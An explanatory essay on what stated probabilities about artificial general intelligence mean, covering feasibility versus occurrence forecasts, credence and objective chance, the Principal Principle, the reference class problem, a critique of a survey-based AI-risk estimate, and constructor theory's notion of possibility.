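# What a probability that advanced AI is achievable measures

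## What a percentage about advanced AI can mean

Researchers, companies and forecasting platforms often state their expectations about advanced artificial intelligence as percentages. People then compare the percentages, average them and argue over which is right. This works only if the numbers answer the same question, and often they don't. Consider three statements of a kind that a reader might meet in a news article or a research paper:

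- "AGI is 90% likely to be possible."
- "AGI is 54% likely by 2040."
- "The chance of AGI this decade is 30%."

AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The 90% claim is about whether AGI can be built. A working system would prove that it can, but AGI could be possible even if nobody ever builds it, so a century without one would not disprove the claim.

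A probability that a system will exist by some date is an occurrence forecast, and a probability that someone could build it by then is a feasibility forecast. The 54% claim is an occurrence forecast because it is about whether someone will have built AGI by the end of 2040. If every government banned the research tomorrow and enforced the ban, a sensible forecaster would cut the 54% sharply but leave the 90% unchanged.

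The 30% claim is also about an event, with a nearer but vague deadline, since "this decade" could mean the 2020s or the next ten years. It differs in using the word "chance". In everyday speech, the word often means only how sure the speaker is, and then the sentence is true if the speaker really is 30% sure. Philosophers use "chance" for a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes. On that reading, the claim is much bolder and could be false even if every expert agreed with it.

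### What the forecasts are about

AGI has no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, treat it as a family of related concepts. Their working definition is a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They score AI systems on ten components of human cognition, such as working memory and visual processing, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 57%. These percentages are shares of the test's total score, not probabilities.

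The surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for two different events. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) define HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), required only a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom conceded that it might have been better to specify "most". The two definitions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in their summary as machines outperforming humans at every task, but later attribute the "most human professions" wording to the survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked about every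 task.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace this definition to the philanthropic grantmaker Holden Karnofsky in 2016. Unlike AGI and HLMI, transformative AI is defined by its effect, so a system that could outperform every human worker would not qualify if its developer never released it. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society begins to change measurably. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be correct.

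### Probability spaces

In the standard mathematics of probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, a probability space has three parts. It starts with the sample space, the full set of mutually exclusive outcomes. Events are sets of those outcomes. The measure, P, gives each event a number and obeys three rules: no number is negative, the whole sample space gets 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities.

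The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates this with a die. The sample space is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. If each face has probability 1/6, the event "even" is the set {2, 4, 6} and has probability 3/6. A conditional probability, the probability of A given B, is a ratio:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

The probability that the die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is therefore 1/6 divided by 3/6, which is 1/3.

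These rules do not require each face of a die to have a probability of 1/6, since a loaded die also obeys them. They also do not fix the list of cases, so someone has to decide, for instance, whether a coin that lands on its edge counts as an outcome. Both gaps matter for AI. The 54% claim divides the future into "AGI exists by the end of 2040" and "it does not", while the 90% claim divides the possibilities for what anyone could build. A division of the sample space into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out is called a partition, and a percentage has no definite meaning until the reader knows which partition it belongs to.

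### Credence, chance and two kinds of uncertainty

A credence is a person's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that a statement is true. Under one traditional definition, someone whose credence in AGI by 2040 is 0.54 would be willing either to buy or to sell, for 54 pence, a ticket that pays one pound if AGI exists by then and nothing otherwise. This definition has known weaknesses. Some people refuse to bet, and some events change what the winnings are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that the world would end, with a payout of a million pounds if it did. A ticket on transformative AI has a milder form of this problem, since a pound may buy something different in an economy that AI has remade. It is safer to treat the betting price as the price a person considers fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

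A chance is an objective probability that belongs to the world at a given time, whatever anyone believes. For example, a radium atom has a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and it had that probability before anyone had heard of radium. Someone who knows a chance ordinarily adopts it as their credence, but people can also have credences about matters where they know of no chance.

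Uncertainty also differs by source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing a fact that is already settled, while aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in how things turn out. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but, in principle, not aleatory uncertainty.

The distinction between randomness and epistemic uncertainty can shift. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty that looks like plain randomness becomes epistemic. The paper concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of the situation. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that the probabilities people use to describe their uncertainty are always degrees of belief, even where randomness is the cause.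 Even without accepting that whole argument, a reader can treat a percentage about AGI as somebody's degree of belief unless the speaker explains what random process produces the chance.

Uncertainty about whether AGI is achievable at all is epistemic. No random process will decide the question, so a middling probability makes sense as a credence but makes little sense as an objective chance. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Timothy Williamson makes the parallel point that a proposed law of nature may be quite improbable on present evidence although its objective chance of being true is 1. Uncertainty about whether somebody will build AGI by 2040 is partly ignorance of facts already settled, such as how hard the remaining technical problems are, but part of it may be real randomness in discoveries, elections and wars.

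### Four senses of "possible"

"Possible" is no less ambiguous than "chance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot be or cannot happen. All ten have a true reading, for quite different reasons. Several of them help to separate the senses that matter for AI, which run from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. The idea contains no contradiction. The usual definition of logical possibility, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is consistency with the laws of logic. A married bachelor fails, given that "bachelor" means an unmarried man. A spaceship that outruns light passes.
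2. Physical law allows it. The spaceship now fails.
3. Someone could build it with some amount of time, money and knowledge. This asks for more than physical law does, because the laws might permit an arrangement of matter that no builder could ever find or assemble.
4. Given actors could build it by a given date and at a given cost. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, the encyclopedia notes, because planes that fast do not exist yet. An airline that needs one this year is stuck, though an engineer in 2100 may not be. Locked doors work the same way: they stop the visitor who has no key.

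"Achievable" applies to the last two senses. It means that stated agents with stated resources could build the system, whether or not they do. If a date is stated, it means they could build it by then.

If every test is applied to the same system, passing a stricter test means passing the looser ones too, so a consistent person's credence cannot rise as the tests get stricter. To use invented figures, someone might be 99% sure that human-level AI involves no contradiction, 97% sure that physics allows it, 90% sure that someone could eventually build it, and 60% sure that today's developers could do so by 2040 with the money they are likely to have. Any of these four figures could appear in a headline as the probability that AGI is "possible".

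Some published forecasts span more than one level. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Combining the 1,714 answers they received in 2023 gave a 50% probability of HLMI by 2047. This forecast includes a date and requires that machines do the work more cheaply than people, but it doesn't specify who would build them. It is both a feasibility forecast and a conditional one, because it depends on the assumption about science. It does not imply a 50% probability that machines will be doing all the work in 2047.

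Another use of "possible" is not on the list. "It's possible that AGI arrives next year" often means only that the speaker cannot rule it out. Possibility in this sense depends on evidence, and it can differ from what could really be the case. Before chemists had done the work, nobody could rule out that gold had atomic number 78. Yet on the view that philosophers commonly take from Saul Kripke, gold could not have had any atomic number but 79. Similarly, a route to AGI may seem workable for years only because nobody has yet found the obstacle that blocks it.

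### From "could" to "will"

The 90% and 54% claims fit together through a short piece of arithmetic. Nobody can build what is not achievable, so every case in which AGI exists by some date T is also a case in which AGI is achievable. "Built by T and achievable" is then the same event as "built by T", and the ratio formula for conditional probability rearranges to:

P(built by T) = P(achievable) × P(built by T, given achievable).

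The same pattern holds for the die. Because 1 is odd, the probability of rolling a 1 is the probability of rolling an odd number times the probability that an odd roll is a 1: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

For AGI, take a person who is 90% confident that it is achievable, in the sense that someone could build it at some time, and who thinks that if it is achievable there is a 60% probability that somebody builds it by the end of 2040. Then

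0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

So one person can consistently hold both "90% likely to be possible" and "54% likely by 2040". If "chance" in the 30% claim means credence, that person could also accept it by believing that AGI, if achievable, has a one-in-three probability of arriving this decade (0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3).

Multiplying the probability that a system is achievable by the probability that it will be built if achievable gives the right answer only if building the system entails that it is achievable in the sense used. That condition fails if the definition changes between the two probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident that HLMI in the every-task sense is achievable, but the event being forecast is a machine that can do most professions. Someone could build that machine even if HLMI is not achievable. Say the forecaster gives the lesser machine a 70% probability by 2040 if HLMI is achievable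 and 30% if it is not. The product is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but the correct probability is 0.54, because it includes the 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 probability that HLMI is not achievable and the lesser machine is built anyway. The same error arises if "achievable" means achievable by one particular company and a competitor could build the system.

Now take two people, Anna and Ben, who both say that AGI is 54% likely by 2040. Anna gets there by 0.9 × 0.6. Ben gets there by 0.6 × 0.9. If both mean "achievable by someone at some time", their credences divide up like this:

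| Case | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI by the end of 2040 | 54% | 54% |
| AGI is achievable, but nobody builds it by then | 36% | 6% |
| AGI is not achievable | 10% | 40% |

Anna and Ben both put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 54%, so a survey with only that question would show no difference between them. But Ben mostly doubts whether anyone can build AGI at all, while Anna mostly doubts whether there will be enough time, money and will to build it by then. If both became convinced that AGI is achievable, Anna's forecast would rise to 60% and Ben's to 90%.

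The gap widens further if 2040 passes without AGI and they learn nothing else. Each then drops the top row and rescales the remaining 46%. Anna's credence that AGI is achievable becomes 0.36 / 0.46, or about 78%, and Ben's becomes 0.06 / 0.46, or about 13%. After years of giving the same number, Anna would regard the project as late and Ben would regard it as probably hopeless.

Anna and Ben might not disagree, though. Suppose Anna means "achievable by someone, at some time" and Ben means "achievable by 2040". A single person can be 90% confident of the first, 60% confident of the second and 54% confident that someone builds AGI by 2040. The 54% is the probability that AGI is achievable multiplied by the probability that someone builds it by 2040 if it is, which is 0.9 × 0.6 in Anna's sense of "achievable" and 0.6 × 0.9 in Ben's. To find out whether they really disagree, someone has to ask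 each of them who they mean could achieve AGI, and by when.

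## Credence and chance

Anna and Ben both multiply correctly, but that does not make their starting figures reasonable, because someone who is 99% confident of nonsense can still multiply correctly. Philosophers also hold that a person's credences should fit together and be constrained in some way by the world, and chance, if it exists, would provide that constraint.

### Coherent credences

Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident that someone will build AGI by the end of 2040 and 50% confident that nobody will. If credences are fair betting prices, the forecaster would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if AGI is built by then, and 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it isn't. The two tickets cost £1.10 together and exactly one will pay out, so the forecaster loses 10p whatever happens.

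Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey noted in the 1920s that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to one. In 1955 John Kemeny showed that nobody can make a Dutch book against credences that obey the rules. Without Kemeny's result, everyone might be open to a sure loss, and the forecaster's loss of ten pence would not indicate a particular fault in the forecaster's credences.

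A second argument is based on accuracy rather than money. If truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0, each credence can be scored by the square of its distance from the truth, with lower scores being better. The forecaster's credences, 0.6 that AGI arrives in time and 0.5 that it doesn't, have a total score of 0.41 if it does and 0.61 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, would score better in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605. The philosopher James Joyce generalised this result in 1998. For any measure of distance with certain plausible properties, if a set of credences breaks the rules of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is closer to the truth however things turn out.

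Neither argument establishes much on its own. In *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, Hoefer (2007) takes the Dutch book argument to show only that breaking the rules of probability is irrational for someone who has no reason to break them. Both arguments also allow a person to be 99.9% sure that AGI will arrive next Tuesday, provided they are 0.1% sure that it won't.

### The Principal Principle

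People often let an expert set their credences. If you trust a weather forecaster who gives a 10% probability of rain, you will probably adopt 10% yourself. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), gave chance the same role for every reasonable person. He called his rule the Principal Principle:

C(A | the chance of A at time t is x, and E) = x, for any admissible E.

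The upright bar means "given". C stands for the credences a reasonable person would have before any evidence, and A is the statement in question, such as "this coin will land heads at noon". E is further evidence, which is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on the chance of A.

Lewis explained the restriction with a coin. Suppose you are sure that the chance of heads at noon is 50%. You then learn that the same coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. That record ought to make you less certain about the chance, but if it doesn't, your credence in heads should stay at 50%. Lewis called such a credence resilient. In the afternoon, a reliable witness tells you that the noon toss landed heads. This evidence is inadmissible because it bears directly on the result, and your credence should rise to nearly 100% even though you still think that the chance just before noon was 50%.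 Facts about the past are generally admissible, and for a forecast of AGI they would include every test score and investment figure to date.

In *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, Meacham (2010) warns against reading C as a person's current credences. Someone who saw the coin land heads is certain of heads, even on the supposition that the chance was 50%. If C were that person's current credences, their credence in heads on that supposition would be 1, but the formula would require it to be one half.

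Usually nobody knows the chance, and here the principle has its most useful consequence. Take a person whose evidence so far is admissible, and write cr for that person's present credences. Let X1, X2 and so on up to Xn be all the hypotheses about the chance of A that the person takes seriously, with chances x1 to xn. Exactly one of them is true. Then:

1. cr(A) = cr(A and X1) + ... + cr(A and Xn), because the cases do not overlap and leave nothing out.
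2. Each term cr(A and Xi) equals cr(Xi) × cr(A given Xi), by the ratio formula for conditional probability.
3. Each cr(A given Xi) equals xi, by the Principal Principle.

Therefore cr(A) = cr(X1) × x1 + ... + cr(Xn) × xn. A reasonable credence is the average of the possible chances, weighted by the person's credence in each.

In Lewis's example, a person has 27% credence that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be 13.5% + 7.7% + 40.8% = 62%. But they are certain that the chance is not 62%, so it would be a mistake to ask whether 62% is "the real chance". It is easy to make the same mistake with a percentage about AGI.

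### What a chance could be

The Principal Principle also gives philosophers a test for theories of chance. On any acceptable theory, chance must be something that could sensibly govern what people believe.

The simplest theory identifies chance with frequency, so the chance of heads is the proportion of tosses that land heads. A coin tossed only once then has a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, however well balanced it is. The theory has the same problem with AGI, which can arrive for the first time only once. Some frequency theorists instead define chance as the proportion there would be if the trials went on forever. But it is doubtful that there is any fact about how an endless series of tosses would have gone, and even more doubtful that there is one about an endless series of twenty-first centuries.

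Propensity theories treat a chance as a physical tendency, like fragility. Karl Popper developed one in the 1950s to make sense of probabilities for single events in quantum mechanics. Such a theory could apply to a single stretch of history, so it suits AGI better than frequencies do. Loewer's *David Lewis' Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (2004) raises an objection, which goes back to Lewis, that it is a mystery why anyone's confidence should be guided by such a tendency, which Loewer likens to a metaphysical nudge. Paul Humphreys objected that the rules of probability let a conditional probability run in either direction, while tendencies seem to run only one way. For example, a sick patient may have a tendency to test positive, and the rules then allow a probability that a patient who tested positive is sick, but this second probability doesn't measure any tendency of the test result.

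Lewis's own later theory defines chances as the probabilities in the system of laws that best summarises the whole history of the world. Some of the laws may be probabilistic. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity, informativeness and the probability it gives to the history that actually took place. A rare kind of atom can therefore have a chance of decaying even if no atom of that kind ever decays, because a general law covers it. Lewis worried that the balance between simplicity and informativeness might depend on human psychology, but he hoped that one system would be best by any reasonable standard.

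Hoefer keeps the idea that chances are patterns in actual events but drops the requirement that they belong to the laws of nature. He compares the world to a black-and-white photograph of a grey wall. Each grain is black or white, yet any large patch has about the same proportion of white grains. The greyness is real, and nobody needs to explain how each grain got its colour. Philosophers call chances of this kind higher-level chances. Examples are a heavy smoker's chance of lung cancer and a Floridian's chance of being hit by lightning, which exist whether or not anyone could derive the figures from physics.

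### Is there a chance of AGI by 2040?

Lewis's 1980 picture gives the strongest case that there is an objective chance of AGI. In this picture, the past is the trunk of a tree and the possible futures are its branches, each with a chance. The chance that someone builds AGI by the end of 2040 is the sum of the chances of all the branches on which someone does. If the basic laws of physics are probabilistic, such a chance could exist today even though nobody can hope to calculate it.

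The chance of AGI by 2040 would change over time. Lewis describes a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at each fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78% by 11:45. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. In the same way, the chance of AGI by 2040 would have one value in 2020 and another in 2026, and from 2041 it would be either 0% or 100%. A statement of this chance therefore has to specify both the deadline and the time at which the chance holds. When a forecaster moves from 30% to 50%, events may have raised the chance, or the forecaster may have learned something that was already true.

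Hoefer rejects this part of the account. He holds that yesterday's coin toss still has a one-half chance of heads, but that people now have inadmissible evidence about how it landed.

Determinism is the best-known reason to deny that AGI by 2040 has a chance between 0 and 1. If the present state of the world and the laws of nature together fix everything that will happen, the chance seems to be 0 or 1 already. Lewis accepted that conclusion. Hoefer replies that a full description of the past plus deterministic laws would entail the outcome, so it is inadmissible evidence, like the report of a witness to the coin toss. The Principal Principle doesn't apply to someone who has that evidence, so no contradiction follows. Loewer replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that physicists already combine deterministic laws with probabilities over how the world might have started,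 and that those probabilities can belong to Lewis's winning system. Both replies seem strong enough that determinism doesn't settle the question.

A harder problem with assigning a chance to AGI is the lack of a repeated pattern. Hoefer ties every chance to a well-defined setup, such as a decently tossed coin or a shuffled deck. Smoking provides a pattern because there are millions of smokers. "AGI by 2040" specifies an outcome, but not a setup that has occurred many times with different results. Some of the events that could affect it, such as an earthquake that stops a chip factory, may have higher-level chances even if AGI by 2040 does not.

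The same outcome may also have several chances. Wroński (2020), in *Objective Consequentialism and the Plurality of Chances*, argues that this is a problem for moral theories that judge an act by the chances of its results. He suggests that such theories should use the higher-level chance, which helps in the case of AGI only if a higher-level chance exists.

A forecaster does not have to answer these questions. Meacham shows that the Principal Principle constrains even people who don't know the chance. In his example, someone knows only that one of two theories is true, and that the chance of A is one half on one theory and one third on the other. Whatever credence this person gives each theory, their credence in A must lie between one third and one half. A forecaster can reason about AGI in the same way, by listing hypotheses about how hard the problem is and working out a probability of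 success under each. The result is a credence whose quality depends on the list of hypotheses.

### The reference class problem

To fill in that list, forecasters often turn to past cases, but the rate they find depends on which cases they count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a philosopher who wants to know his probability of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a professor, and the proportion who reach 80 differs between those groups. AGI likewise belongs with technologies that people sought for generations, goals that well-funded companies have announced, and breakthroughs predicted by the researchers working on them. There is no reason to expect the same success rate in each. If forecasters narrow the class until it contains only AGI, they have no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

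This looks like a problem for frequency theories alone. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of all the main interpretations have it. It isn't hard to see how this could happen:

- The classical interpretation gives equal probability to each possible case. With two cases, "someone builds AGI by 2040" and "nobody does", the probability of AGI is 1/2. If the forecaster splits the first case into "an American company", "a Chinese company" and "anyone else", it becomes 3/4.
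- In the logical interpretation, probability measures how far evidence supports a statement. Rudolf Carnap's version depends on the language in which someone states the evidence.
- Propensity theories need a description of the setup that has the tendency, and a different description may bring a different tendency.
- Subjectivists who ask that credences match frequencies have to pick a frequency. Those who ask only for coherence avoid the choice, but they also have no advice to give about which number to hold.

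One response is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. Hoefer, following Hájek, points out that the probability of heads given that he flips a fair coin is one half, while the probability that he flips the coin typically doesn't exist. On this approach, "the probability of AGI, considered as a long-sought technology" can be legitimate, and so can the other versions, but the forecaster still has to decide which one to act on.

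Better statistical tools are unlikely to help either, because AGI is a single case. Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that such tools can ease the problem for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, but can't solve it for a single case.

### Two people who both say 10%

In another example, developers make one attempt at AGI each year until they succeed. The forecasters are Ann and Ben (a different Ben from the one paired with Anna). Ann is sure that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Ben assigns a 50% probability to AGI being impossible and 50% to each attempt having a 20% chance of success.

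Ann says 10% when asked about next year. Ben also says 10%, the weighted average 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2, although he is certain that the chance is not 10%.

Then ten attempts fail. Ann regards the failures as bad luck and nothing more, so she still says 10%. Ben has to compare how well his two hypotheses predicted the failures. If AGI is impossible, ten failures were certain. If each attempt had a 20% chance, the probability of ten failures was 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.107. His credence that AGI is possible becomes

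(0.5 × 0.107) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.107) = 0.097.

Multiplying that by the 20% chance gives about 1.9% for the next attempt. Some published forecasting models treat years without AGI in a similar way.

| Credence in success | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, at the start | 10% | 10% |
| Within ten years, at the start | 65% | 45% |
| Eventually, at the start | 100% | 50% |
| Next year, after one failure | 10% | 8.9% |
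| Next year, after five failures | 10% | 4.9% |
| Next year, after ten failures | 10% | 1.9% |

A single number such as 10% can't convey this difference in how firmly people hold a forecast, because it gives only the average of the chances a person considers possible, not how widely those chances are spread. Some theorists would instead describe Ben's state of mind with a range of probabilities. A simpler remedy is to ask forecasters what probability they would give after ten more years without AGI.

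A credence isn't better just because it is firm, though. Ann's credence is resilient because she is certain about the chance, and nothing in the example justifies that certainty. On her view, fifty failures in a row have a probability of about 0.5%. If they happened, she would still say 10%, and most people would think she should have started to doubt her assumption long before.

### A distribution over probabilities

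Ben's two hypotheses form a very simple distribution over probabilities. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) used a much larger one. He wrote the essay for the philanthropic Future Fund's contest on the risk from advanced AI. He asked how likely it is that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, given that somebody invents AGI. The fund's central figure was 15%, and it had said that 3% would be low enough to change its direction in a major way.

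Bates borrowed a model in which six steps all have to happen before catastrophe. He asked 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in the subject, for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. He multiplied the average answers together and got 18.7%.

He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, he picked a survey answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer keeps the product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a final step at 100% leaves that unchanged. About half of the artificial forecasts came out below 3%, while about 5% came out at 50% or more. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. He gave 1.6% as a single figure for the risk.

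That 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. To calculate this mean, you multiply the n odds, take the nth root, and convert the result back into a probability. For risks of 1% and 50%, this gives about 9%, while the ordinary mean is 25.5%. The ordinary mean of Bates's 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%, about six times his headline figure, and their median was just under 3%.

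Rheingans-Yoo objected that the headline figure doesn't follow from the distribution. Even if we accept a 33.2% probability that we live in a world where the risk is below 1%, and a 7.6% probability that we live in one where it is above 35%, our probability of catastrophe need not be the geometric mean over those worlds. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* made the point with the law of conditional probability. If the 5,000 figures are the risks in 5,000 equally credible worlds, the overall probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, which is also the weighted average that follows from the Principal Principle.

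Suppose 200 planets face a danger like this one. The risk is 1% on half of them and 50% on the other half, and nobody knows which planets are which. About 51 will be destroyed, so the mean risk, 25.5%, is the right figure for insuring any one planet. The median can be even further off, since someone who gives 51% to a harmless world and 49% to certain doom has a median risk of zero. The geometric mean would make Ben's credence in AGI next year zero too, because one of his two chances is zero. He would then give away a ticket that he thinks has a 10% probability of winning.

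The commenters also noticed that the simulation wasn't needed to find the ordinary mean. Because Bates drew the answer for each step independently, the mean of the products approaches the product of the means. When he checked, he got 9.74%, and the small difference is probably due to missing answers in the survey. His original 18.7% came from multiplying the geometric means of odds for each step. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from changing where he took the geometric mean, and it doesn't show that acknowledging uncertainty makes catastrophe less likely.

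Bates granted that the choice of summary figure was debatable but defended the distribution, arguing that "means are misleading". For example, people have slightly fewer than two legs on average, but trousers should not be made to fit that average. Similarly, the best policy may differ between a low-risk world and a high-risk one, and a policy designed for a 10% risk might suit neither. He recommended that funders spend much more on finding out which kind of world this is.

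A funder who has to decide today whether to buy protection at a given price should use the ordinary mean. A funder who can pay for research first also needs the distribution, because the value of the research depends on how far it could move the estimate. Ann would pay nothing to learn whether AGI is possible, since she is already sure, but Ben might pay a lot. Neither funder needs to use the median or the geometric mean as the probability of catastrophe.

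The distribution is less well supported than the argument about how to use it. After a commenter asked about the effect of the most extreme answers, Bates removed outliers and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Another commenter pointed out that the same person's answers to different steps seemed correlated, and drawing each step independently does not account for this.

The most serious objection is that Bates's survey couldn't distinguish between respondents who gave the same probability for different reasons. One commenter imagined two respondents who both give humanity a 50% probability of surviving AGI. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks AI is equally likely to be easy to make safe, in which case we survive with 99% probability, or very hard, in which case we survive with 1% probability. Bates had asked for single figures, and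 some respondents told him they couldn't answer accurately because their views had two peaks. His 5,000 forecasts would have been the same whether the survey was full of people like the first respondent or people like the second. The forecasts show how much respondents disagreed with one another, but not how uncertain any one respondent was.

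## What it means to give a probability to a possibility

The second of those two respondents is unsure about something that is already settled, namely whether AI is easy or hard to make safe. So is anyone who says "AGI is 70% likely to be possible", if "possible" means that the laws of nature allow it. The argument for reading this 70% as a credence goes like this:

1. Describe a kind of machine, such as a computer that does every job at least as well as a typical person.
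2. Either the laws of nature allow a machine of that kind or they don't, and nothing that happens from now on will change which.
3. When a matter is settled in this way, its chance is 0 or 1.
4. The chance that the laws allow the machine is therefore 0 or 1, so it isn't 70%.
5. Someone who says 70% is either mistaken about the chance or reporting a credence.

A 70% probability that advanced AI is achievable can be reasonable even though the laws of nature already settle whether it is. The top card of a shuffled deck is also settled, but a player who hasn't looked should be 1/52 confident that it is the ace of spades. The shuffle justifies that probability. Nobody knows of a similar random process that picked the laws of nature, so the 70% needs some other justification.

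### Are the laws settled?

Step 2 resembles a principle in logic that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. In other words, what is possible doesn't depend on which possibility comes about. Whether the principle is true depends on the kind of possibility.

The principle that whatever is possible is necessarily possible holds if a physically possible world is one with the same laws as ours, because all such worlds allow the same things. It may fail if a physically possible world is one where nothing breaks our laws. For example, a world containing only one particle, drifting in a straight line forever, breaks none of our laws, but its own laws might be far simpler than ours and rule out computers. Computers would then be possible without being necessarily possible.

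The principle clearly fails for practical possibility, which depends on circumstances that could have been different. A door that is open today could have been locked. Whether advanced AI is "achievable by 2040 with the money available" also depends on such circumstances, so the argument covers only what the laws of nature allow.

The argument requires only a weaker claim than the full principle, that our laws stay the same however the future goes from here. Lewis's later theory of chance poses a small problem even for this claim, because it treats laws as the best summary of all of history, including the future. Some very strange futures would make a different summary the best one. If today's laws give those futures a tiny chance, there is a tiny chance that the laws are not what they seem. This might move the chance that AGI is possible very slightly away from 0 or 1, but it is hard to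 see how it could produce anything like 70%.

### Is there anything between possible and impossible?

In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch proposes rewriting the fundamental laws of physics as statements about which transformations of physical systems can be brought about and which cannot. He calls a transformation a task. A constructor is anything that can perform a task and remain able to perform it again, such as a catalyst in a chemical reaction. A task is possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately it can be performed or on how well devices can retain their ability to perform it. Otherwise it is impossible.

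Deutsch argues that every task is either possible or ruled out by a law of nature. If the only obstacle is that people lack the knowledge or the wealth, the task is still possible. If the obstacle would remain whatever anyone knew, then the statement that it would remain is itself a law of nature, and the task is impossible. He compares two explanations of why a perpetual motion machine fails. An inventor who is told that the axle turns the wheel too weakly may spend years on better axles, while one who is told that the machine would violate a conservation law can stop.

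The claim that every task is either possible or impossible is less controversial than constructor theory, because "impossible" covers every task that isn't possible. The argument about the 70% would therefore still hold if constructor theory were false. Deutsch grants that the principles he proposes may be false. He also rejects Lewis's view that laws merely summarise what happens, because he holds that laws forbid things.

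Deutsch and Marletto (2025) go much further in *Constructor theory of time*, concluding that probability has no exact physical meaning. Probability needs several possible outcomes, but they require that a device that transforms one object in a certain way would do the same to any other object of the same constitution in the same state. If they are right, nothing has a fundamental chance strictly between 0 and 1, and every percentage in this debate must measure something else. A reader can accept the argument about the 70% without accepting their conclusion.

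### Which machine?

Deutsch's definition of "possible" is stricter than the ordinary one. Human professionals make mistakes, and most people would call a machine AGI if it made mistakes at the same rate. If the laws of physics prevented anyone from reducing those mistakes below some level, flawless work would be an impossible task even though AGI was possible. Deutsch handles such cases by defining more lenient tasks, which specify how much error is acceptable. A percentage for "AGI is possible" also needs to specify this.

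"Every job" is also ambiguous. It could mean that for each job there is a machine that can do it, or that one machine can do them all. Deutsch and Marletto use an example from quantum physics to show that the first can be true when the second is false. If you know the axis along which a particle's spin points, you can build a device that reverses the spin. You can do this for any axis, but quantum theory rules out a single device that reverses the spin of every such particle without information about its axis.

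The surveys' definition of HLMI uses the plural "machines", so it seems to require only a machine for each task. Most definitions of AGI require a single system. Someone could therefore be 95% confident that HLMI is possible and 70% confident that AGI is, without inconsistency.

A loose description can also produce a percentage that reflects uncertainty about a word more than uncertainty about nature. Suppose someone is certain that the laws of nature allow one machine and forbid another, more capable one, and is 70% sure that most people would call the less capable machine "AGI". They might well say that AGI is 70% likely to be possible, even though they have no doubt about which machine the laws allow.

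Once we describe a possibility carefully, the remaining uncertainty is about nature, or about what follows from what we know of it. Deutsch observes that people have often disputed whether simple-sounding tasks are possible, including controlled fusion, immortality and, in the past, aeroplanes. He thinks such disputes have so far depended more on intuition than on science. People who argue about whether machine intelligence is possible try to rely less on intuition and more on science.

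### Ways things might be

If AGI is in fact possible, a person who is 70% sure of this still gives 30% to its being impossible. What is that 30% a share of? A probability needs a sample space, and philosophers usually build one out of possible worlds, which are complete ways the world could have been.

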